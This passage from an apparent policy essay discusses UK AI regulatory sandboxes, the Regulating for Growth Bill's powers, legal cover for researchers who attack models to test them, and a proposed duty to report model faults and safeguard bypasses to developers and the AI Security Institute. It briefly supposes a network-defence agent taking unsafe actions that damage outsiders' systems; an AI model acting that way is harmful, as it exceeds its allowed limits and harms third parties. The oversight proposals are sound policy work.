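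Even this modest version brings regulators together over one product. In a UK government example, a law firm building a tool that draws on its clients' files wants to know what it must do before fine-tuning the model on client data. It can ask two legal regulators and the data protection regulator together. A clinic or a bank might have the same question about its own records, and the data protection regulator's part of the answer would largely apply to them too. This lesson is about the rules, though, and nobody in the example measures how the model behaves.

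The full Lab needs new legal powers, which the government intends to create through its Regulating for Growth Bill. According to government guidance on sandboxes from July 2026, ministers could suspend or change a law for a trial and make the change permanent if the evidence showed it was safe and effective. In September, HM Treasury promised in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the powers would be ready to use in 2027.

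These powers could be broad, as even supporters recognise. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Long Finance likens the plan to "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and hopes the comparison is accurate. Henry VIII powers let ministers change Acts of Parliament without passing a new one. Changing rules quickly is attractive when models change every few months, but it could also make a rule permanent on the evidence of a few closely supervised volunteers.

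Others want the government to go further. In a House of Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, a peer called the Lab "an excellent intervention" but objected to dealing with AI one bill at a time. BILETA (2026), an association of technology law academics, asked for legal protection for researchers who attack high-risk models to test them. This protection would let outsiders test general assistants thoroughly without waiting for the developer to join a sandbox.

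According to Pinsent Masons, the same bill would strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth, without undermining core aims such as safety. Regulators are already reluctant to publicise failures in their own sandboxes, and a stronger growth duty might make them more reluctant.

### Getting British findings to the people who can use them

The government promises in its guidance that the sandboxes will share "insights and learning" openly, but the guidance sets out no way for findings to reach the model's developer or the AI Security Institute. If the Lab's next round found that a model invented clauses in contracts, the legal regulators would know, but the developer and the Institute would find out only if somebody chose to tell them.

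Requiring participants, as a condition of entry, to report any fault that seems to come from the model could fix this with little extra work. Each report would give the exact model version, the type of input, the output before anyone corrected it, and the steps to reproduce the fault. It would go to the developer and the Institute without the participant's name. The Institute could rerun the case on later versions and warn other regulators if the fault came back. If a report described a way around a safeguard, the developer would need time to fix it before anyone published the details.

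Reynolds's objection to a British AI law applies much less to this arrangement, because the duty would fall on firms that had applied to a British sandbox, not on foreign developers. However, some firms might avoid the sandbox if they thought a report could reveal their business plans. Developers could also ignore the reports they received, although the Institute would at least have a record that they knew.

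The same HM Treasury announcement in October included early work on a sandbox for AI agents that defend computer networks in industry, public services and critical infrastructure. This sandbox would be a good place to try such a condition, because the agents would work in many sectors at once and one that took unsafe actions could damage systems belonging to people outside the trial.
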